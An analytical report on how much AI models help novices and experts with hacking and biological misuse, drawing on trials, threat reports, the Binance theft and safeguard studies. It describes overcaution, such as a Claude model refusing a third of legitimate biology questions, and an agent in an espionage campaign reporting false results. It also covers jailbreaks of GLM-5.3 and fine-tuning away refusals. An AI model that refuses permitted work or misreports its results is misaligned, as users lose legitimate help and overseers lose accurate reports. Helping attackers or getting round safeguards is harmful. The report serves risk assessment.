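Anthropic's data on ordinary use of Claude Code suggest that an agent that writes its own code makes programming skill less valuable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. A success counted as verified if there was firm evidence of it, such as a program passing its tests.

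Knowledge of the particular task mattered more. Novices at the task had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. In sessions where something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Expertise in this study depends on knowledge of the task, whatever a person's job title. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if he knows which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notices when it breaks one. Likewise, an office programmer who has never attacked a system would be a novice at hacking. If the finding carries over to hacking, agents should reduce the advantage that technical users have over complete novices, while specialists should keep more of theirs. Most of the benefit of expertise came from reaching an intermediate level,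 so an attacker might need only a working knowledge of hacking to use an agent nearly as well as a specialist.

The study also found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The division was similar in the trial by Yu and colleagues, where people mostly chose the targets and the agent carried out the attacks.

These results call for caution because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and a person whose session goes smoothly may look more knowledgeable. Anthropic also had no comparison group without Claude Code, so the results measure how well people do with the agent, not how much it improves their performance. A novice who goes from 0% to 15% gains as much as an expert who goes from 18% to 33%, so the data are compatible with skill-levelling even though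 experts succeed more often.

Expertise may also help less in hacking than in ordinary software work. Deciding whether a bookkeeping program is correct takes knowledge of bookkeeping, but an agent can usually tell whether it has gained access to a machine, so it can keep trying without a person to judge its work. Choosing a worthwhile target and avoiding detection take more judgement, but most hacking challenges don't test these skills.

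### What to compare when the agent does the work

RAND's first trial compared people with and without a chatbot, which was a sensible way to measure the value of advice. That comparison no longer measures what matters most when a person can hand the whole task to an AI agent. If RAND repeated the trial with chatbots from 2026 and again found little uplift, a developer would be wrong to conclude that its new agent was safe to release.

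*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Suppose 5% of novices can complete an attack unaided, the agent alone completes it in 90% of runs, and novices with the agent succeed 60% of the time. The agent's uplift is 55 percentage points, but novices using it fall 30 points short of the agent alone because they fail to install it, give confused instructions or stop too early. A simpler installer could close much of that gap without improving the model. A developer that tested only the model would notice no change, though the risk from novices would have risen by up to half.

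To estimate marginal risk in late 2026, a developer would also need to compare novices who have a new agent with novices who have the best agent already available, but none of these studies does so.

An attacker's budget may matter more than it used to. AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to benefit. A novice with a larger budget might therefore get further than a technical user with a smaller one. Researchers who report uplift without stating how much participants could spend omit a factor that a real attacker can easily change.

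Contest records give some idea of what is happening outside trials. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of data from picoCTF, a hacking contest for students and other learners that had 14,286 participants in 2026. In most earlier years, 20% to 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge. In 2026 nearly half did, more than double the share in 2025.

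The timing fits the spread of agents, but Kearns and colleagues couldn't see who was using AI. Some first-time participants aren't novices, and the challenges vary in difficulty from year to year. The records are still useful because they cover thousands of people who chose their own tools, whereas researchers running a trial have to decide in advance which tools to test. But that free choice also means the records can't be used to measure how much any one model contributed.

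Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that people will pass models around much as script kiddies once passed around attack tools. The comparison is a good one, except that an agent can often rewrite a script that fails.

### Targets that nobody defends

The main limitation of RAND's follow-up, according to its researchers, is that nobody was defending the targets by watching for intruders, blocking suspicious connections or disconnecting machines after an alarm. Sperisen and colleagues think challenges without defenders may soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and they recommend tests with active defenders. Such tests would be much more complex and expensive, and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

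Opus 4.6 can fail to complete longer attacks even when no one is defending the network. AISI tested seven models, of which Opus 4.6 was the newest, on its practice network with limits of up to 100 million tokens, and the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. "Solved every challenge" therefore applies only to RAND's challenges, and it doesn't mean that a novice with Opus 4.6 could take over a whole company.

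Defenders could make long attacks much harder still. If they had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each step, an agent that never made a mistake would complete a 32-step attack only about 19% of the time. But an agent that needs less than an hour leaves them little time to react. RAND's results can't show which effect would be larger, and it probably differs between a bank with security staff on duty overnight and a dental practice with no security staff.

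Sperisen and colleagues limit their strongest warning to systems whose owners haven't installed available security updates. They consider it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many of these systems or will be able to very soon. An undefended practice target is a fairly realistic stand-in for such a system. A small online shop that hasn't updated its software for two years, for example, probably has nobody watching its network at night.

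## Misuse observed outside the laboratory

Real attacks can reveal things that a practice network can't, because criminals choose their own targets and some of those targets have defenders. Most of the detailed records come from the companies whose models the attackers used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic tried to judge uplift by how much AI increased the speed, breadth and depth of the attacks.

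In one case, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist listed 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Claude helped write the attack tools, and a group of agents did much of the searching and checking. Claude also helped the activist exploit a previously undocumented flaw in common website software and build a search engine for finding people by name in stolen data.

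Anthropic says that in this case AI turned a low-level activist into a serious threat. The activist's skill is hard to judge because Claude did so much of the programming. But someone who can direct several agents for a month, while hiding among the legitimate users of stolen accounts, is probably not a novice. Without a model, the activist might still have broken into a few badly maintained websites, but fourteen organisations and a working search engine would have been a lot for one person.

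Another group, based in China, targeted about fifty organisations and had agents looking for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. CyberScoop called the operation "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". Two of the operators were undergraduates, but they weren't beginners. Both studied computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. They would probably have found some flaws without Claude, only more slowly.

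The most skilled attackers in the report were spies whom Anthropic linked to a known Russian state group. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected one of their programs, AI agents rewrote the program until it was no longer detected. The group would almost certainly have spied on Ukraine anyway, but it would have needed more people or time.

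These three cases are better evidence that one skilled person can now do the work of a team than they are for Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, made the narrower claim about an earlier case, in which one criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations within a month. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes him as saying that a "sophisticated actor" could now do alone what might once have taken a team of such people.

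### The ransomware seller and the automated spies

The clearest case of a low-skilled attacker is one that Anthropic described in August 2025. A criminal sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) for $400 to $1,200 a copy. He seemed unable to write or repair the essential parts of the software without Claude. Anthropic said such work would previously have required years of training.

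Without a model, he probably couldn't have made his ransomware. But his customers' victims might not have been better off, because the customers could have bought from other criminals, who had been selling ransomware for years. His uplift was large, but the marginal risk depends on whether he was cheaper or easier to find than his competitors, or attracted buyers who would otherwise have bought nothing.

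Three months later Anthropic reported a largely automated espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools and had it break into systems and steal data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers still had to check its results. A state can hire people to do this work, so without Claude the group would probably have run a similar campaign against fewer targets at once.

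By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download the software that coordinates the agents. This fits the view that specialists benefit first and less skilled people follow, in this case less than a year later.

### Skill among banned accounts

Judging how much skill usually matters takes more than a few striking cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much damage was done or possible.

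The attacker's assessed skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28), statistically accounting for about 8% of the variation. The highest scores went to people who used the model inside a network they had already entered, which only a small minority did. Most used it to prepare, for example by writing malicious software.

Guru and colleagues infer that the people who gain most from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled. They may be right, but the score can't establish this because it measures how worrying a case is, not how much AI helped. A specialist who would have succeeded without AI can score very high. The analysis also covers only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it probably misses the most careful attackers.

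The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better models may explain some of this increase, and so may better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

### Scientists and weapons engineers

Anthropic's September report also includes five biological cases, all involving working scientists rather than novices. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. Some were planning research that could make viruses more dangerous but could also help develop vaccines.

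Users got varying amounts of help from the models. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks, and Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. This may have saved the applicant weeks, but a trained scientist could presumably have written an application without the model.

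A group in Yemen is a better example of a model supplying a skill that people lacked. Its members were building guided weapons and used Claude Code in place of software engineers. Anthropic says the groups in its weapons cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. This group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Without a model, it would have had to recruit programmers or wait. Such people are specialists in one part of a task and novices in another, so a trial that sorts participants into novices and experts could easily leave them out.

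### Who had the AI in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Within days, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted an expert who saw the theft as a sign of a coming wave of AI attacks. Binance didn't publish its first account of the theft until November 3, four days later.

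According to that account, the operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and eventually used a third engineer's computer to take the money. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) and other coverage reported that the hackers had also used one of Binance's internal AI tools.

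Ori Segal, who runs a security company, thinks this was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the tool helped the hackers reach two more engineers' computers. He says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Segal has a commercial interest, since his company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. But his argument is easy to check against Binance's account of the hack, and the other steps are old tricks.

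The identity of the suspects supports him, because they didn't need a chatbot to teach them how to rob an exchange. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The FBI had already blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

Segal's argument is limited because the hackers may have used a model even for steps that didn't require one. They could have used AI to write the fake recruiter's messages or to choose their victims, and Binance would have no way of knowing. The thousands of apparently automated transactions that moved the money afterwards don't show whether the hackers used AI, since ordinary software can also make such transactions.

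For a decision about delay, the most important fact is that the tool belonged to the victim. Withholding a new model from the public keeps it from attackers who would have signed up for it, but does nothing about a tool the victim has already installed. The theft is therefore a reason for companies to restrict what their own AI tools can access, and it provides very little evidence about uplift.

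Weak attributions also get into the statistics. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One of its April entries, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (2026), ties more than $1.4 billion of losses to AI. The entry's machine-written explanation is that a news article made the link. Counts of such entries therefore partly measure how often journalists mention AI.

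### Whether attacks have increased

If models were making many people much more capable of carrying out attacks, attacks should have become more common or more damaging as the models improved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps respond to serious cyberattacks, publishes some of the most useful figures.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 430 incidents in the year to August 2024, up from 371 the year before, according to its *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*. The total was almost unchanged the following year, at 429, but the number it classed as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204, according to CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*. Their share of the total therefore rose from about a fifth to nearly half.

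The timing doesn't support crediting AI with this jump, because most of that year passed before any model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. Many of the incidents also involved hostile states or capable criminal groups. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a more recent figure of over 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, about three-quarters of them believed to be linked to states. That figure covers a different category of incident, so it can't show whether the earlier rise continued. The NCSC's figures would also miss much of what novices do, because a break-in at a small online shop rarely becomes a national matter.

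The number of flaws found has clearly risen as the models have improved. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, the widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. But officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploit flaws. The NCSC's head expects one soon because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

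The gap has several possible explanations. Companies may be fixing the flaws before criminals find them, or criminals may be slow to change their habits. Attackers also already had plenty of flaws to use. The NCSC says that even state-linked hackers often use flaws that already have a fix, so a thousand new ones may not help attackers much.

Another measure is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. According to an NCSC assessment described in ADS's *Report warns AI threats increasing cyber risk*, this time had already shrunk to days by May 2025, and the agency expected AI to shorten it further. Most of the decline so far must have causes other than AI, since it came before the best hacking models. Anthropic has reported break-ins completed in two or three hours, but that is how long attackers took once they had a way in.

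Financial losses are even harder to interpret. According to *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026), Binance's founder told the Oxford Union that the cryptocurrency industry suffers three or four hacks a day and that AI is helping the attackers. He gave his figure just after the biggest theft of all, which was more than four times the total in the OECD entry. A year's losses can therefore depend mainly on whether one skilled group happens to succeed.

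### What the records leave out

Threat reports have no comparison group. When Anthropic says that an operation would have needed a team a year earlier, it is making an expert guess. The guess may be good, but nobody observed a similar activist working without Claude.

Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and it says the ones in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel. A company may want to show off its vigilance or the power of its models, and may be reluctant to publicise its failures. Readers can't tell how many dull or unsuccessful attempts there were for each case in the report. Even in the influence campaigns the report describes, most of the content drew little or no genuine attention.

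Developers never find out about some misuse. Attackers who use stolen accounts look like paying customers, and those who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't appear in any developer's records. One person in China who was building military targeting software with Claude also connected it to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could learn of the second model only because he was also using Claude.

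Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. That is mildly reassuring, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the period ended, and was offline for part of that time. The finding also can't show what criminals would have done with Fable 5 if its classifiers hadn't been diverting hacking requests. The cases show that attackers could already do a good deal with models Anthropic considered safe enough to release without Fable's restrictions.

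### Common harms and rare ones

Observation works best for harms that happen often. Suppose a country normally records 400 serious break-ins a year. The count would usually vary by no more than about 40 through chance alone. If new models doubled the true rate, a count near 400 would be almost impossible, unless defences had improved just as much or many victims hadn't noticed. The NCSC's observation is therefore evidence that AI had not caused a huge increase in exploitation by November 2026. It can't rule out an increase of 5%, or a surge that starts the following month.

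The same reasoning fails for catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack was 1% before capable models and that they have raised it to 5%. Two years without an attack would then be about 90% likely, compared with 98% if the models had made no difference. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after two years without an attack, think it about 52% likely that the models made no difference. The evidence would favour that possibility by twenty to one only after about 73 years without an attack, and the models would have changed many times by then.

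## How much uplift remains behind safeguards, and in open-weight models

Most attackers have to use a hosted model with its safeguards in place. In laboratory tests, researchers often switch some of these off to find out what the model can do. A decision to release a hosted model should depend mainly on residual uplift, the help people can still get with the safeguards on, because that is what the release would give them.

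The ranking of two models can change once safeguards are taken into account, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' success rate with the internet only | 5% | 5% |
| Success rate with the model, safeguards off | 35% | 15% |
| Success rate with the public version | 7% | 14% |
| Uplift from the bare model | 30 points | 10 points |
| Residual uplift | 2 points | 9 points |

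Model A is much more capable, but releasing model B would help novices more. Model A's uplift stays low only while its safeguards hold. If there were a 10% chance that they would fail completely, the expected uplift would be 4.8 points instead of 2. A developer therefore still needs to know what the model can do without safeguards.

Measuring both kinds of uplift in one trial would take three groups: people with no model, people with the public version, and people with a version whose safeguards are off. None of the trials described so far had all three. Active Site turned off the developers' classifiers, so its laboratory trial can't show how much help the classifiers would have blocked.

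Tests without human participants can more easily separate a model's capability from its safeguards. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. But the testers had disabled the US models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model, but the assessment didn't measure how the public versions of the US models would perform.

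Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their results also don't show whether a skilled and patient attacker could get past Claude's safeguards.

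### What refusals did in the trials with people

In RAND's hacking trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40% (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups, according to Aguirre and colleagues. Refusals slowed them down, but the trial had no group without refusals, so nobody knows how many more would have finished an attack without them. By April 2026, public Claude models could solve the same challenges when Sperisen and colleagues gave them simple instructions, so any safeguards those models had didn't prevent it.

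In the body of the on-screen biology study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In the summary, this becomes the stronger claim that 89.6% reported little difficulty, which suggests that safeguards barely slowed people down. But the 89.6% could include participants who never mentioned safeguards.

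The participants were also answering test questions that a biologist might ask for legitimate reasons, so a model's answer doesn't necessarily mean that a safeguard failed. And only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safeguards. The study is good evidence that the ordinary safeguards of mid-2025 didn't hinder novices, but it provides little evidence about the classifiers developers have added since.

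### Why a refusal rate misleads

A refusal rate doesn't show how much knowledge a model contains, or what a user can get from it after the first refusal. For example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025, scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, the copy scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%.

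In July 2026, Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, proposed replacing the refusal rate with four separate measurements:

| Measurement | What it counts | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Correct answers to ordinary biology questions | Higher |
| Interference | Share of legitimate questions that lead to a warning, a cut or a refusal | Lower |
| Selectivity | Share of sensitive questions that lead to one, minus the share of similar but harmless questions that do | Higher |
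| Hazardous knowledge | Correct answers on a test of dangerous biology | Lower |

"Uplift" here means the change in each measurement compared with a chosen reference, such as the same model without an extra filter. Mahato doesn't combine the four measurements into one score, because that would hide the trade-off between usefulness and risk. One set-up is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. The set-ups that no other clearly beats form a frontier, where a developer can improve one measurement only by doing worse on another.

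The method also works out which safeguard deserves the credit. Suppose a company adds its own filter to a Claude model. If Claude refuses a question first, the filter never sees an answer to check, but a simple count of blocked questions would credit the whole system. Mahato splits selectivity into two parts:

total selectivity = selectivity of the model's own refusals + selectivity added by the filter

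This changed the result of his main test, which covered two models with three filters each. To pass, a set-up had to interfere with no more than 20% of ordinary laboratory questions, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and be reliably selective. Two of the six set-ups passed, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The better one blocked all 47 sensitive questions but also 21 of the 47 harmless counterparts, for a selectivity of 55.3 points. Claude's own refusals accounted for all of that selectivity, and the filter added nothing. In the other passing set-up, the filter lowered selectivity by 4.3 points.

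Mahato then tried both set-ups on 104 new pairs of questions. Both blocked about 90% of the questions they were supposed to block. But one also blocked 30% of the harmless questions and the other 40%, so both exceeded the 20% limit.

The paper's main weakness is that it has no human participants. It measures what a system blocks, not whether a novice becomes more capable, so its "uplift" isn't uplift in the usual sense. The labels marking questions as harmless or sensitive come from public datasets, and independent experts haven't confirmed the labels for the 104 new pairs. The filters were simple examples rather than the classifiers that large developers use. They couldn't improve Claude Opus 4.5's results on the 47 sensitive questions, because Claude had already refused them all.

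Mahato also couldn't establish whether partly censoring an answer made it safer. He asked other language models to judge whether edits had made answers more or less revealing, and they were right only 36% to 59% of the time, below the 90% he had required. A developer that reports how many answers it "redacted" may therefore not know how much useful information they still contain.

### The cost of false alarms

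False alarms mostly affect people who work on sensitive subjects. The filters in Mahato's two successful set-ups interfered with fewer than 4% of ordinary laboratory questions, but with nearly half of the harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones. On another set of legitimate biology questions, chosen to reveal excessive caution, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33% and Gemini 3.5 refused none. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, so the rate could be much higher among virologists or security engineers.

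Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when few users are malicious. Suppose people ask a model a million questions about viruses, and 100 come from people who mean harm. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others will stop 95 harmful questions and about 20,000 harmless ones. Blocking fewer harmless questions usually means letting more harmful ones through.

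Blocking a defender's request can leave a security flaw unfixed for longer. The same refusals that slowed RAND's participants would slow a hospital engineer checking her own network. She might then switch to a model with weaker safeguards, in which case the developer would lose a customer and the classifier would have prevented nothing.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter attackers better than refusals, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. This seems a bad idea for a public service, because a biologist who would have looked elsewhere after a refusal may build an experiment on the false answer.

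### Verified access for professionals

Developers try to reduce false alarms by verifying users' identities and relaxing safeguards for those with a legitimate need. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic does this with Mythos. OpenAI has offered a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and made it more permissive in June 2026, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

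In the invented example, if verified researchers asked three-quarters of the harmless questions and were exempt from the classifier, false alarms would fall from about 20,000 to 5,000. The classifier would still catch the same 95 harmful questions, as long as no attacker had been verified.

Attackers can steal a verified user's account, though, and a qualified person can have bad intentions. The laboratory researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would probably have passed a credential check. Verified access therefore protects better against novices than against specialists. Developers can reduce these risks by monitoring verified users, but only if they keep the model on their own computers.

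Registration also favours large organisations. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need such a tool as much as a bank does, but has no compliance department to handle registration.

### What safeguards can do once the weights are public

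The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or block its users, who can often remove its trained refusals. For a user with the skill to do this, the residual uplift is at least as large as the uplift from the bare model, and it may be larger because the user can also train the model further.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous skills out of a model by filtering its training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way, and found no substantial difference in biology scores.

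Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. In October, Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The cut may have made the model worse at hacking, but in December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it still matched Anthropic's restricted model from June on three new practice networks.

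Defenders benefit from open weights too. Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

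### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss in July 2025 when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it. He said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that it couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later, on August 5.

The worst-case study by Wallace and colleagues contributed to the decision to release. Developers had usually tested whether an open-weight model refused harmful requests, which says little about what it could do in the hands of someone who had altered it. OpenAI therefore played the part of a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing and to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. It then compared them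 with models that already existed:

- **Biology, compared with a closed model.** The altered gpt-oss was one point better than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. In outside tests by SecureBio, the two scored about the same.
- **Biology, compared with open-weight models.** The altered version was generally the best of the open-weight models, and it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 in SecureBio's tests. But on most of OpenAI's tests, some existing open-weight model already scored as well as the unaltered gpt-oss, or nearly so.
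- **Hacking.** Extra training hardly helped, and every version scored below o3. On simulated networks, all the models failed completely unless they had hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance what was already possible.

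The comparison with other open-weight models matters most for marginal risk. OpenAI's biology tests used a version of o3 that rarely refused requests and was never released to the public. A criminal whose requests the public o3 refused could therefore have gained more from gpt-oss than the two models' similar test scores suggest.

OpenAI didn't give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them. It may also understate how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and outsiders can keep improving the model for years. The tests had no human users, so they don't show whether a novice would benefit. Still, training the model for the worst case was much more informative than counting its refusals, and the finding that gpt-oss added little was reasonable for August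 2025. The researchers warned about the cumulative effect of a series of such releases.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once an equally capable open-weight model is available. To estimate how long that takes, researchers find the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and compare their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On practice networks, GLM-5.2 matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

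Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of its own, which use combined scores from many tests:

| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

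*How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may tune open-weight models to the public tests, in which case the private tests give the better estimate. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the gap.

In December 2026 AISI reported that the gap between closed and open-weight models had stayed about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over one practice network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, either model could be better. Kimi refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model could take over AISI's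 hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so, which means the strongest closed models were still ahead.

Safeguards are useful even with a gap of about five months. They stop people who can't or don't switch to the open-weight model, and defenders can use the time to repair flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model. But the benefit of a classifier shrinks as open-weight models catch up, while its false alarms continue. A developer should therefore review its hacking safeguards whenever a comparable open-weight model appears, and may be able to relax some of them.

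Doing the same for biology based on these figures would be risky. AISI warns that its hacking results can't be extended to other abilities, and a model that trails by five months in hacking could trail by more or less in virology. Safeguards also differ between subjects. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with, so a novice might get more help from it even if it were less capable in biology.

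## Arguments for and against delaying a release

A developer whose model is several months ahead of open-weight models has time to delay its release, but the delay does little good unless somebody uses that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks what people who want to slow AI down would do with the extra time. He thinks there was no good answer in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. His essay is mostly about losing control of AI, but the same question applies to delaying a single model because of misuse risks.

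### What a delay buys and what it costs

If a model is good at hacking, delaying its release gives companies time to find and fix software flaws before attackers get the model, provided that the developer gives those companies access first. The developer can also use the time to improve its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had held back some models until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

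Better evidence usually takes longer to gather. Six weeks is enough to repeat the tests of the model alone and perhaps run a small planning trial, but not to run a laboratory trial like Active Site's, in which the participants' work alone took eight weeks.

Waiting also keeps a choice open, because a developer can release a model later but can never take back published weights. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Winter and Bullock of the research institute LawAI, is about governing AI under uncertainty, and the institute favours policies that preserve flexibility. But the option to decide later is valuable only if new information could change the decision. A developer that would release its model whatever the tests found gains nothing by running them first. The option is also less valuable for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw the model after release.

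During a delay, the public goes without the model. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which is one reason Amodei feels progress is urgent. Six weeks without a new chatbot will rarely cause a death, especially if medical researchers get early access, but small losses add up over millions of users. Defenders without early access also lose a tool.

The developer may also lose customers to a company with weaker safeguards. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that even a six-week delay in training is "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

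### A six-week delay in numbers

Suppose a new model would help attackers do 10 units of harm a week until defenders have repaired the flaws it can find. Defenders need the model to make the repairs, which take six weeks. The model would also give the public 4 units of benefit a week. The numbers are invented.

| | Harm averted | Public benefit forgone | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay, with early access for defenders | 60 | 24 | 36 |
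| The same, but a rival releases an equal model after two weeks | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Six-week delay, with no early access for anyone | 0 | 24 | −24 |

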